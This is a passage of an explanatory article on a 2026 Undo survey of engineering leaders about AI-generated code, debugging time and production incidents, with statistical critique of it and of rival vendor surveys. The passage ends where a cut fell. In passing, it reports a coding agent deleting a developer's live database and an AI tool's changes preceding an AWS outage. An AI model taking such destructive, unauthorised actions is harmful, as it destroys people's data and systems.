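# The 2026 Undo survey on AI-generated code, debugging and production failures

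## What are coding agents, and how does their code reach a live system?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, reads a codebase (all the source code behind a program), writes and changes code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is done. Agents write code quickly, but most of the argument about them is over who checks the code, how often it breaks, and how long it takes to fix. Undo, a British company that sells debugging tools, put these questions to 300 senior engineering leaders in a survey published in October 2026. The answers are hard to judge without knowing roughly how an agent works and how a change gets from a programmer's screen to customers.

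### How an agent works through a task

An agent combines a large language model with software called a harness. The model on its own can only produce text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The harness feeds the result of each action back to the model, which picks the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one of the most popular agents, describes a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, in which one task can involve dozens of actions.

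Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of asking an agent to add a "like" button to a website. The agent might first find and read the project files that display posts and those that store them in the database. It then edits several files so that the page has a button, the server has a function that adds one to a post's count, and the database has a field for the count. Next it runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the software behaves as it should. Suppose an old test fails because it expects a post to have five fields and posts now have six. The agent reads the error message, corrects the outdated line and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it stops and hands back what Anthropic calls "something it believes works", which no real user has tried yet.

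The tools of a few years ago only suggested the next line or two as the programmer typed, or returned a snippet of code in answer to a prompt. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the snippets were inaccurate enough that developers had to review them by hand and debug them repeatedly. An assistant in the editor typically has access only to the open file. To add the like button with such a tool, the programmer would have accepted or refused a dozen separate suggestions, run the tests and tracked down the failure. With an agent, the programmer may not look at the code until the whole change is finished.

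How closely a developer supervises an agent depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and command. Recent versions start interactive sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not protect databases or software already running elsewhere. In *State of Play*, a talk at the QCon London software conference, Böckeler (2026) traces the same move from autocomplete to autonomous agents and argues that senior developers now have a different job, much of which is building the constraints and checks that an agent works within.

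### From a finished change to a production incident

The like button now exists on one developer's machine. To get it into the product, the developer (or the agent) opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can read before it joins the main codebase. This usually triggers continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every proposed change, often with many more tests than the agent ran. A colleague reads the changed lines and approves them. The developer then merges the change, and the team later releases it to production, the live system that customers or the business use. Teams release anywhere from a few times a year to many times a day.

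Now suppose the new function has a flaw. It reads the current count from the database, adds one, and writes the total back. If two visitors press the button at the same instant, both reads return 41, both writes store 42, and one like is lost. Every test passes, because each test presses the button only once. Software engineers call a defect that passes all the tests and reaches production a test escape. A missing like matters little, but the same flaw in a program that updates bank balances would lose somebody's money. The company would then have a production incident, which is an unplanned fault or outage in the live system.

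Human programmers have made this particular mistake for decades, but Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, thinks agents make this general type of mistake more common. In *Undo CTO*, a guest article for Computer Weekly, he says AI-generated code (code written mainly by an agent or assistant, whether or not a person reviewed it) often looks accurate enough to pass the test suite but fails in production in one very specific situation.

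People can disagree about whether an agent caused an incident, even inside the company that suffered it. Fortune (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had allowed Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, to make. Amazon called it "user error". Both descriptions could be right, since a tool can make a harmful change that a person should not have allowed. A manager asked whether such an outage was "linked to AI" could reasonably answer yes or no.

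Debugging, or finding and fixing the reason a program misbehaves, happens at almost every point on this route. The agent did some when the old test failed. The developer may do more after trying the button by hand, and again if continuous integration finds a conflict with somebody else's work. A reviewer's question can also lead to more debugging. Debugging after an incident tends to be the most expensive, because customers are waiting and the exact conditions may be hard to recreate. It is also when it matters most to distinguish a failure from its root cause, the fault that sets it off. In the banking example, the failure appears on a customer's statement, while the root cause is a harmless-looking function several files away.

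Williamson defines debugging broadly. On SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging* (2025), he said that it starts "the instant you've typed in your first code" and includes writing tests and investigating slow performance. He put programming at about 30% of a developer's work, from statistics he had seen, and guessed that debugging makes up 80% of that. On those figures, debugging takes about 24% of working time and typing in code about 6%, even without coding agents. Other engineers use the word only for chasing faults that somebody has reported, so the two groups will give very different answers when asked how many hours they spend debugging.

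### Two measures of failure

Software teams have standard metrics for how often releases go wrong and how quickly teams recover. Two of these metrics come up often in the debate over coding agents.

The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or a reversal. A team that releases 80 times in a quarter and has to fix or reverse 4 has a rate of 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Datadog's *What Are DORA Metrics?* recommends matching each incident to the release that caused it and counting the releases with at least one incident, so a release that causes three outages counts once. The rate doesn't reflect how many releases a team makes, so if agents help the same team release 160 times a quarter and the rate stays at 5%, customers get 8 bad releases instead of 4.

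Mean time to resolution is the average time from the start or detection of a fault to its repair. If four faults in a quarter took half an hour, one hour, two and a half hours and eight hours to resolve, the mean would be three hours. Without the eight-hour fault, it would be 80 minutes, so one hard bug can more than double the figure for the quarter.

Two companies that both quote a "mean time" for recovery may also have timed different things. Atlassian's *DORA metrics* starts the clock when the team encounters the problem, so the hours a fault ran unnoticed overnight aren't counted. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, stops its clock when service returns. A team can often restore service in minutes by going back to the previous version, and the days it may then spend looking for the root cause aren't counted either. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software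 delivery metrics*, explains that the programme renamed its measure "failed deployment recovery time" in 2023 because the old "mean time to recover" mixed failures caused by software changes with outside events such as a data centre losing power. In 2024 the programme added a measure of the share of releases that are unplanned work to fix bugs.

### Coding agents in late 2026

A coding agent can now take a feature or a bug fix from request to tested change without help. If a user asks Claude Code to fix a fault in a login system, it finds the relevant files, makes coordinated edits, runs the tests and, if the user wants, commits the result to the project's history. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes a developer and former sceptic who guessed that a task that would once have taken a week now took two days.

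Williamson dates the turning point to the middle of 2025, when models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 became good enough at writing code for large companies to commit to them. Firms that normally spend six to twelve months considering a new tool "threw caution aside", he told Deslandes (2026), in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried*. He also said that agents were now dealing with the shallow bugs that Undo's debugging tools used to handle, and that he had shipped software in TypeScript, a programming language he has never learned.

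Surveys give very similar figures for how many developers use AI for coding. Dubach cites three. The analytics company DX found that 92.6% of 121,000 developers used AI coding tools at least monthly, the toolmaker JetBrains measured 93%, and DORA's 2025 report gave 90%. These figures date from early 2026 or before and cover all AI coding tools, including autocomplete, so the share of developers who used agents must have been lower. Other evidence suggests that agents had already become the usual way to work for many developers. Most of the more than 300 developers Newport surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 described a shift from writing their own code to instructing agents. Claude Code, which went on general release only in May 2025, is the most popular AI coding tool in Jellyfish's *State of Engineering Management Report* (2026).

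According to Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), 60% of AI-generated code enters codebases. The figure is based on two years of telemetry, which is data that development tools record automatically, from 22,000 developers. It is a share of the AI tools' output, not of all the software. Jellyfish and Faros AI both sell products to engineering managers, so they have an interest in the subject.

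### Undo and Coleman Parkes

Programmers Greg Law and Julian Smith founded Undo in Cambridge in 2005. Its product records a program's execution so that an engineer can replay it and inspect it forwards and backwards, a technique called time travel debugging. An early funding notice from Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercial arm, compared the recording to a "black box". An ordinary debugger pauses a running program and only steps forward, so after a fault has occurred, an engineer has to run the program again and hope that the fault recurs. With a recording of the faulty bank program, the engineer could start at the wrong balance and step backwards to the moment when the two updates overlapped.

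Undo's customers tend to have very large, old and mission-critical codebases, in which a single bug in production can cost millions of dollars. In the interview with Deslandes, Williamson described code from 20 or 30 years ago that works until somebody changes a part that looked safe, and whose authors nobody can find. Undo lists SAP, Nvidia, Bloomberg, Cisco and Siemens among its users. Since agents arrived, the company has also sold its recordings for agents to consult. It calls this "runtime context", meaning a record of what a program did while running, such as the order of events and the values of variables. Undo therefore benefits when engineering leaders believe that AI-generated code is hard to debug, which is a good reason to read its survey closely but does not establish whether the leaders' answers were accurate.

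Undo hired Coleman Parkes to run the survey. Craft's *Coleman Parkes Research Competitors and Similar Companies* lists the firm as a specialist in business-to-business research, which questions managers about their companies. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) calls it an independent research firm working on Undo's behalf. Undo has a product to sell, so it matters both that an outside firm ran the survey and that Undo paid for it.

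## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders for Undo in July and August 2026. About four in five linked a recent production incident to AI coding tools, and nearly as many said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The leaders also said their engineers spend far more time debugging than producing code. Undo concludes that AI has moved the bottleneck in software development from writing code to understanding and fixing it.

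### Who answered

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the engineering-management site LeadDev, describes the respondents as leaders at large US and UK companies that build mission-critical software on complex codebases. Undo's examples of such software are trading platforms and networking infrastructure, where a small mistake can do damage far beyond a failed test. Most of Undo's customers are also companies like these. The survey is weak evidence about start-ups, or about a small team building a website from scratch.

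The respondents manage engineers and answered for their organisations, so the survey's figures for the hours an engineer spends debugging each week are managers' estimates.

InfoQ says the survey was about coding agents, but Stokel-Walker's wording of the incident result refers to "AI-coding tools". A leader could therefore have answered yes because an autocomplete tool produced a faulty line.

### The results

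Some of the results are shares of the 300 leaders, while others are average hours or a share of code.

| Finding | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Had a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools in the last six months | 81% | Leaders (about 243 of 300) |
| Had met serious defects, poorly optimised code or test escapes in production | More than nine in ten | Leaders (more than 270) |
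| Had seen an AI hallucination lead to the wrong root cause | 93% | Leaders (about 279) |
| Have release cycles no faster than before AI | 79% | Leaders (about 237) |
| Time engineers spend debugging | 16.9 hours a week | Average per engineer |
| Time engineers spend producing code | 9.8 hours a week | Average per engineer |
| Reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it | 35% | AI-generated code |

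The 81% figure covers the six months before July or August 2026, so it starts in January or February, when many developers were already working mainly through agents. It counts each leader once, however many incidents the company had, so a bank with one ten-minute outage adds as much to the total as a bank with thirty serious ones. "Linked to" could cover a bug in code that an agent wrote, a harmful command that an agent ran on a live system, or an engineer's mistake after taking bad advice from an assistant.

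The figure of more than nine in ten combines three different problems. A serious defect might be a wrong bank balance. Poorly optimised code gives the right answer but takes too long or uses too much memory. A test escape, which is a bug that testing missed, can be trivial or disastrous, and companies had plenty of them before AI. A leader who had seen only a slow web page would count the same as one who had seen corrupted customer records. Stokel-Walker gives no time limit for this figure, so some of these problems may be more than six months old. The article's context implies that the problems came from AI-generated code, although the sentence reporting them doesn't mention AI.

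In the survey, 93% of leaders had at least once seen an AI hallucinate while debugging. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from an AI model. Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent why a customer's balance is wrong. The agent reads the code and confidently blames the way the program rounds interest payments. The engineer rewrites the rounding and the tests pass, but the next day another balance is wrong, because the root cause was two updates arriving at the same instant. The 93% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, or how often an agent finds the right cause. Even an agent that was correct 99 times out of 100 would produce a wrong diagnosis fairly soon in a large company.

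The question about release cycles is the only one in the table that compares the present with the time before AI. "No faster" includes companies whose releases have become slower, and the other 21% presumably release faster. A release cycle is the time between versions of the software, so a company that ships every three months, perhaps because its customers won't install updates more often, could put twice as many features into each release and still answer "no faster". Even so, at least 60% of the leaders must have reported both an AI-linked incident (81%) and no gain in release speed (79%), since the two shares add up to 160%.

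### Hours and understanding

Engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging, about 1.7 times the 9.8 hours they spend producing code, according to their managers. In a 40-hour week, that would leave 13.3 hours for meetings, design, planning and all other work.

These hours depend on what the leaders counted. An engineer might spend an hour describing a feature to an agent, half an hour reading what it wrote, and another half hour asking it to fix a failed test. One manager could count all of this as producing code, while another could count half of it as debugging.

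The denominator is also unclear in the result on understanding. The 35% could be a share of all the code that AI tools write, or only of the code that ships. On Faros AI's figures, only 60% of AI-written code enters codebases, so the first reading would mean that roughly 58% of the code that survives (35 ÷ 60) ships before engineers fully understand it. On the second reading, the figure is 35%. The leaders probably meant the second, since code that nobody keeps doesn't need to be understood.

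"Fully" is also a strict standard. A reviewer may know exactly what a new function does without having checked how it affects other parts of the program. Most large companies would probably admit to shipping some human-written code in that state too, but Stokel-Walker reports no figure for human-written code to compare with the 35%.

### How Undo explains the results

Undo's explanation is that AI has sped up the first stage of software development but left the later stages much as they were. "We've kind of unbottlenecked the bugging phase," Williamson told Stokel-Walker, joking that engineers can now put bugs into software faster than ever. He said AI still misunderstands requirements and edge cases, the unusual situations a program has to handle.

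Williamson thinks old, large systems make this worse because they depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. A trading program might work only because one message has always arrived before another. An agent can't learn this from the code if it isn't documented there. It could change the program to send both messages at once, and the new version could pass every test and then fail on the first busy day.

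Programmers used to learn how their code worked by writing it, but an agent can produce a large part of an application in seconds, and the engineer who has to fix or maintain it may never learn it in the same detail. Williamson has called AI a "code machine gun" because it produces a lot of software without making it any easier to check or maintain. On this account, AI saves engineers time on writing code, but they spend most of that time reviewing and fixing its output and getting to know the codebase.

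The hours reported in the survey show why Undo cares so much about the later stages. An engineer spends 26.7 hours a week on coding and debugging. If better agents halved the coding time and debugging time stayed the same, the same work would take 21.8 hours, and the engineer could finish about 22% more in a week. Halving the debugging time instead would cut the total to 18.25 hours and allow about 46% more. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer could finish at most 58% more. These estimates assume that faster agents don't change the number of bugs.

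It is less clear that the bottleneck has moved. Before the survey, Williamson wrote in a guest article for Computer Weekly that writing code "was never the bottleneck", because developers spend most of their time understanding code. Business Reporter's *Setting New Standards for Engineering Productivity and Release Velocity*, a white paper that Undo sponsored, had also argued by February 2026 that the real constraint was debugging and code comprehension, and that engineers spend most of their time understanding existing systems and diagnosing failures. If that was true before agents, they can't have moved the bottleneck away from writing code, but they may have made the existing one worse by producing more code to understand and debug.

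To tell these two accounts apart, we would need to know how many hours the same engineers spent debugging before they had agents. The closest figure is Williamson's rough guess from 2025 that debugging took four times as long as typing in code. The survey's ratio is only 1.7, but Williamson was probably using a very broad definition of debugging and the leaders a narrower one, in which case the comparison can't show which account is right. Taken at face value, the lower ratio would mean that debugging now takes less time relative to coding, which is the opposite of what Undo argues.

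Greg Law, Undo's co-founder and chief executive, puts more weight on what agents can't see. Undo launched its product for agents in June 2026, shortly before Coleman Parkes began its survey. In the announcement, *Undo Brings Fully Automated Root Cause Analysis to AI Coding Agents*, Law said that agents "don't have an intelligence problem, they have a context problem". A model that can't see what a program did has to guess, and Law thinks this causes hallucinations. The 93% result fits this explanation well, but it fits others equally well, such as a model that reasons badly about information it does have. In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, a November opinion piece for TechRadar whose full headline ends with "yet", Law (2026) returned to the difficulty engineers have in understanding and fixing what AI writes in minutes.

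Drawing on the survey, Undo's report recommends that companies judge AI by defect rates and mean time to resolution, and pay less attention to the number of lines of code. A team that doubles both its lines of code and its defects will look twice as productive if its managers count only the lines. Williamson also told Deslandes in July that companies should stop trying to use up their token budgets (what they allow engineers to spend on AI models) and start measuring the return. The advice is sensible, though none of the results Stokel-Walker reports is a defect rate or a mean time to resolution.

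### What the headlines added

LeadDev's headline, "AI code causes real world production outages", is based on the 81% of leaders who reported a "production incident or service outage linked to its use of AI-coding tools". The headline changes "linked to" to "causes" and omits incidents that were not outages. It also attributes the outages to the code, whereas the leaders were answering about the use of the tools. Stokel-Walker's text keeps the more careful wording, but LeadDev's short description for search engines and social media refers to outages "as a result of AI code".

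LeadDev's subheading, "Faster code, slower debugging", suggests that each bug takes longer to fix, but the survey's finding that engineers spend many hours debugging doesn't show this. A team that used to fix five bugs in ten hours and now fixes ten in 17 hours spends more time debugging but fixes each bug faster.

Stokel-Walker's article also says that engineers debug for so many hours "largely because" 35% of AI-generated code ships before they understand it. This could well be true, since unfamiliar code takes longer to repair, but the two figures are separate averages across all the leaders surveyed. To support the connection, Coleman Parkes would have to show at least that companies that ship more code that their engineers don't understand also spend more hours debugging. Even then, the cause might be something else, such as an unusually old codebase.

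InfoQ's headline goes further than LeadDev's in one respect, stating that AI-generated code "Increases Debugging and Failure Rates" and "Creates a Comprehension Gap", meaning a difference between the code a company runs and the code its engineers understand. The published hours don't include an earlier figure, so they can't show an increase. The 81% isn't a failure rate either, since it is a share of leaders and not of releases. A leader whose company had halved its change failure rate since adopting agents would still be counted in the 81% if a single incident in those six months was linked to AI.

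## How much can the survey's numbers show?

The survey makes it likely that most large companies with complex software have had an incident that somebody linked to AI tools. It can't show the increase in InfoQ's headline, because none of the published answers about debugging or failures compares AI-generated code with human-written code, or the present with the past.

### Sampling error and selection

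If Coleman Parkes had picked its 300 leaders at random, the share whose companies had had an incident could still differ from the true share by chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people surveyed. For 81% of 300 people, the margin is about 4.4 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 77% and 85%. The margin for the 16.9 hours of debugging depends on how much the leaders' answers varied, but Stokel-Walker reports only the average.

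No list of all engineering leaders exists, so nobody can sample them at random. Research firms usually find executives through panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, often for payment, and then screen them by job title and company size. Managers who have recently dealt with an AI-linked outage may be more willing to answer questions about AI than those whose agents have caused no trouble. Stokel-Walker doesn't report how Coleman Parkes recruited its respondents or how many people declined to take part.

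The margin of error doesn't account for differences in who chose to take part. Suppose leaders whose companies had an incident were twice as likely to take part as other leaders. The true share would then be 68%, well below the range of 77% to 85%. Surveying 3,000 leaders in the same way would shrink the margin to 1.4 points, but the result would still be 13 points too high.

Even so, only a very large bias would overturn the basic result. For the true share to be only half, leaders with an incident to report would have to be more than four times as likely to take part as leaders without one.

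### One incident among thousands of changes

The 81% is the share of companies that had at least one incident in six months. A company that makes enough changes to its software will eventually have one, even if nearly all the changes are fine.

Suppose each change made with AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident. The chance that one change is harmless is 0.9999, and the chance that two are harmless is 0.9999 × 0.9999. In general, if p is the chance that a change causes an incident and N is the number of changes, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A company that makes 16,600 such changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident. That is about 640 changes a week, or one a week from each of 640 engineers, which is plausible for a large company.

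| Chance that a change causes an incident | Changes in six months | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 165 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,660 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,600 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 49,800 | 2.5 | 92% |

Companies where 1 change in 100 fails could therefore give the same survey result as companies where 1 in 10,000 does. The calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that all changes are equally risky and fail independently. In practice, a change to a payment system is riskier than a change to a button's colour, and the 300 companies must differ a lot in how many changes they make.

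Suppose the company making 16,600 changes gets better agents, which triple its output and halve the chance that any one change fails. Its expected number of incidents over six months rises from 1.7 to 2.5, and its chance of having at least one rises from 81% to 92%. That would be worse for its customers and on-call engineers. Leaders could therefore be right to complain about more incidents even if "failure rates", the term in InfoQ's headline, were falling.

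The same formula is useful for checking other surveys. In 2025 Harness, which sells software delivery tools, reported that 45% of deployments involving AI-generated code lead to problems and that 72% of organisations had suffered at least one production incident from such code, according to CIO Influence. If "problems" meant production incidents, an organisation would have an 83% chance of at least one after three such deployments. Many of the problems must therefore have been much milder.

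If Coleman Parkes had asked the same leaders about incidents linked to human-written code, perhaps nearly all of them would have said yes. Digiworld's *Enterprise teams and IT suppliers are not adequately prepared* quotes Barry Morris, a former chief executive of Undo, as saying that "bug free software does not exist". A high figure for human-written code wouldn't show that people write worse code than agents, because a company may have far more human-written code in production. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents and the number of changes for each kind of code.

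### How much did engineers debug before AI?

Stokel-Walker writes that engineers "now" spend 16.9 hours a week debugging, which suggests that they used to spend less. Coleman Parkes asked the leaders to compare their release cycles with those before AI. It may have asked the same about debugging, but Stokel-Walker doesn't report an answer.

In late 2012 Undo asked five MBA students at Cambridge's business school to work out what bugs cost software companies. They found that developers spent half of their programming time finding and fixing bugs, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge MBAs find software bugs that costs the industry $316 billion* (2013). In its own summary, *Bugs cost industry 316 billion USD a year*, Undo changed "programming time" to "a software developer's time", which would normally include meetings and other work besides programming.

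Whether debugging has gone up or down depends on this small difference in wording. In the 2026 survey, debugging takes 16.9 of the 26.7 hours a week that engineers spend debugging and producing code, or 63%. If the students' figure was 50% of programming time, the share has risen by 13 percentage points. If it was 50% of all working time, engineers used to debug for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and now debug for about three hours less.

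Undo also worked with a Cambridge MBA project in 2020. Undo's *What is the actual cost of software failures?* describes the project, which estimated that developers spend 26% of their time reproducing and fixing failing tests, not counting other debugging such as work on faults that customers report. Finding and fixing a failure from the backlog took 13 hours on average, and 83% of respondents said they couldn't keep all their tests passing. Coding agents didn't exist then, but the same survey result today could easily lead to a headline about AI.

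*Today Was a Good Day*, a study of developers' working days, found a much lower share, with about 11% of their time going to debugging and fixing bugs, as The Third Bit's *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025) notes. On some days the share reached 32%. Williamson's guess on SE Radio in 2025 works out at 24%, which includes time spent writing tests.

| Source | What it counts | Share of time | Hours in a 40-hour week |
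|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge students, in Undo's wording | Finding and fixing bugs | 50% | 20 |
| *Today Was a Good Day* | Debugging and fixing bugs | 11% | 4.4 |
| Cambridge project, 2020 | Reproducing and fixing failing tests | 26% | 10.4 |
| Williamson, 2025 | Debugging, broadly defined | 24% | 9.6 |
| Undo's survey, 2026 | Debugging, as leaders estimate it | 42% | 16.9 |

The survey's figure of 16.9 hours is within the range of earlier figures, 4.4 to 20 hours. These figures probably differ more because of definitions and who answered than because software work has changed. Researchers don't have a much better baseline. Winter, Bowes and colleagues, who study how developers fix bugs, quote another researcher, Böhme, calling it "a scandal how little we know about debugging".

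Some other surveys have asked about change directly. ITPro's *AI coding tools aren’t the solution to the unfolding developer crisis* reports that 67% of developers in a Harness survey said they spend more time debugging AI-generated code. This comes closer to supporting InfoQ's headline, although it relies on developers' memories. Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* reports that CloudBees, another seller of software delivery tools, found that 81% of respondents had seen an increase in production issues attributable to AI-generated code. A company had no such issues before it used AI, so even one would be an increase, and the total number of issues could have stayed the same or fallen.

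Comparing a company with its own past has a weakness too, because other things change over the same months. Suppose that debugging rises from 12 hours a week to 17 after a company adopts agents, but also rises from 12 to 15 at similar companies that haven't adopted them. The agents would then account for about two of the five extra hours. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) apply it to 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. These results don't show whether production incidents increased, because faults caught in review never reach production.

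### What leaders can know

Few companies record debugging as a separate activity, so most of the leaders must have estimated their engineers' hours. The engineers might also have struggled to give a figure. In late 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a study in which developers timed their own tasks. METR (2026) reported that some found this hard when using agents because they often worked on something else while the agent was busy. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*, reports that developers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

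Managers may also see AI differently from the people they manage. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A leader who assumed that engineers' weeks were like their own would overestimate the time engineers spend on corrections.

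If some leaders guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel out in an average of 300 answers. The gap between debugging and producing code is also fairly large. To close it, the leaders would need to have counted about three and a half hours a week of producing code as debugging, or around 43 minutes a day. That is a big mistake for one manager to make by accident, but all of them could make it if they counted the time engineers spend checking an agent's work as debugging.

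Leaders probably know more about incidents than about hours. Large companies usually investigate serious outages and write up the causes, and senior managers read the reports. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail business had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents and now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior ones. Its managers presumably had good evidence about the causes before they slowed down their engineers.

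But an incident "linked to" AI tools needn't involve faulty code. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the site's live systems, including a database with years of course data. A leader whose company had this happen would rightly answer yes to the survey question, but reading an agent's code more carefully doesn't stop the agent from deleting a database.

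Researchers use a stricter test to attribute faults to AI-generated code. Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for fixes whose descriptions explicitly blamed a problem in AI-generated code. The search found 914, which the research team then read by hand to remove false matches. This method connects each fault to a particular piece of code, but it still relies on the developers' judgement of what went wrong. It also can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the AI-generated code that nobody had to fix.

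Leaders put the share of AI-generated code that ships before engineers fully understand it at 35%, and of the survey's figures this is the hardest for them to know. No development tool records what engineers understand, so leaders have to judge it themselves. Companies like these also had poorly understood code long before AI, since Deslandes mentions 30-year-old code whose writers can't be traced. The 35% is best read as a sign of how worried leaders are, and they have good reason to worry if they think about a third of their AI-generated code ships without being fully understood.

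Coleman Parkes chose leaders whose companies have complex codebases, where debugging probably takes longer than elsewhere. ITPro's *Clunky tech is costing developers 20 working days a year* reports that only a quarter of the US developers in a Lokalise survey said they spent more time debugging than writing code. Undo never claimed to describe all software, but InfoQ's headline leaves out the restriction to complex codebases.

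### Undo's interest in the result

Undo had commercial reasons to want these results. According to its blog, it announced a $37 million investment on 15 June 2026 and launched its product for coding agents on 24 June. Coleman Parkes began the survey in July. Undo had already said in its launch announcement, *Undo Brings Fully Automated Root Cause Analysis to AI Coding Agents*, that agents alone were "unequal to the task" of tracking down complex bugs.

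Undo soon used the survey as sales material. Its briefing paper *Bring Runtime Context to Your Coding Agent* offers "data from 300 engineering leaders" on why AI stalls on complex code, next to a claim that Undo's recordings make root cause analysis up to 100 times faster. A banner for the research report is also at the top of the product page *Automate root cause analysis with AI*. Undo had used the Cambridge projects in the same way. Its summary of the students' work adds that users of its debugger spent 26% less time debugging, and its account of the 2020 project ends by recommending time travel debugging.

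A sponsor can get the result it wants by choosing the questions, without anyone faking an answer. Stokel-Walker, for example, reports a figure for AI's wrong diagnoses but none for its correct ones.

Hiring an outside firm like Coleman Parkes makes it harder for a sponsor to fill the sample with friendly customers or quietly drop answers it dislikes. But the sponsor normally still decides what the survey is about and which results to advertise.

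Undo had also published very similar figures before the survey. On its home page, *Automate finding the root cause of complex bugs with AI*, preserved in a third-party copy from January 2026, Undo wrote that engineers spend 30–50% of their time debugging hard bugs and less than 25% writing code. Six months later, the leaders' estimates came to 42% of a 40-hour week for debugging and just under 25% for writing code. Undo may know its market well, in which case the match makes the survey's hours more believable. It also suggests that these hours were already normal at such companies, rather than a recent effect of coding agents.

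## Do other surveys report the same failures?

At least four other companies that sell tools to software teams published surveys on AI-generated code in 2026, and their respondents also reported frequent problems in production. The surveys asked different questions, so their similar percentages don't measure the same thing. Google's DORA research programme ran a much larger survey, which found an association between AI use and less reliable releases but didn't ask respondents whether AI had caused a fault. Its latest results come from the summer of 2025, when most respondents had never used an agent.

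### Similar percentages, different questions

In March 2026 the research firm Censuswide surveyed 500 engineering leaders, engineers and developers at US companies for Qodo, which sells AI code review. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports that one in four organisations had also suffered a complete outage. Lightrun sells tools for debugging live software. Its report, *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), draws on responses from 200 leaders in reliability and operations, the departments that keep live systems running.

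In surveys by CloudBees and New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, most respondents said things had got worse. However, most of New Relic's respondents also rated AI-generated code higher than human-written code at review.

| Survey and sample | What the sponsor sells | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo: 300 senior engineering leaders, US and UK | Time travel debugging | Leaders with an incident linked to AI coding tools in the last six months | 81% |
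| Qodo: 500 US leaders, engineers and developers | AI code review | Organisations that have ever had an AI-related production incident | 89% |
| CloudBees | Software delivery tools | Respondents who saw more production issues attributable to AI-generated code | 81% |
| New Relic | Monitoring of live systems | Respondents who reported more incidents | 78% |
| Lightrun: 200 reliability and operations leaders | Debugging of live systems | AI-generated code that needs manual debugging in production | 43% |

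Undo's 81% and CloudBees's 81% measure different things. A company that has one AI-linked incident every six months would count towards Undo's figure but not towards CloudBees's, because its incidents aren't increasing. Qodo's 89% is higher than Undo's 81%, but Undo asked only about the last six months, and a company is more likely to have had an incident over a longer period.

Lightrun's 43% is the lowest number in the table but the most alarming, because it is a share of the code. A company that ships 1,000 similar AI-generated changes in a quarter would have to debug about 430 of them in production. That is far above the failure rates software teams usually report. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), only about 18% of respondents said that more than 32% of their changes degrade their service and need a fix. Lightrun may have used a looser definition, since an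 engineer can debug something in production without any customer noticing a fault.

Lightrun also reports that 88% of organisations need two or three redeployments to publish a single AI-generated change. This is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure. If 57% of changes work when first released, and each redeployment has the same chance of working, the average change needs only about 0.75 redeployments (0.43 ÷ 0.57). The leaders were probably thinking of their most troublesome changes.

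Company size can easily distort such results. In Qodo's survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees reported a complete outage caused by AI-generated code, compared with 27% at companies with 2,501 to 5,000. Qodo blames a lack of automated gates, checks that stop a merge if the code breaks company policy. Only 68% of the largest companies have them, compared with 84% of the mid-sized ones.

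But larger companies also make more changes. By the earlier formula for the chance of at least one incident, a company's chance of an outage would rise from 27% to 40% if it made only about 1.6 times as many AI-assisted changes. The largest companies have at least twice as many employees as the mid-sized ones. If they also made twice as many changes, at the same risk per change, 47% of them would have had an outage, rather than 40%. They may therefore have fewer outages per change than the mid-sized companies, despite having fewer gates.

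New Relic's two results can both be right if teams now release much more code. Reviewers can also miss faults. In Qodo's survey, the most common complaint, from 30% of respondents, was that AI-generated code looks highly accurate but contains subtle bugs or invented logic. Reviewers would rate such code highly before it failed. Even so, 94% of Qodo's respondents said they were confident in the code AI tools produce.

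### Sponsors with similar interests

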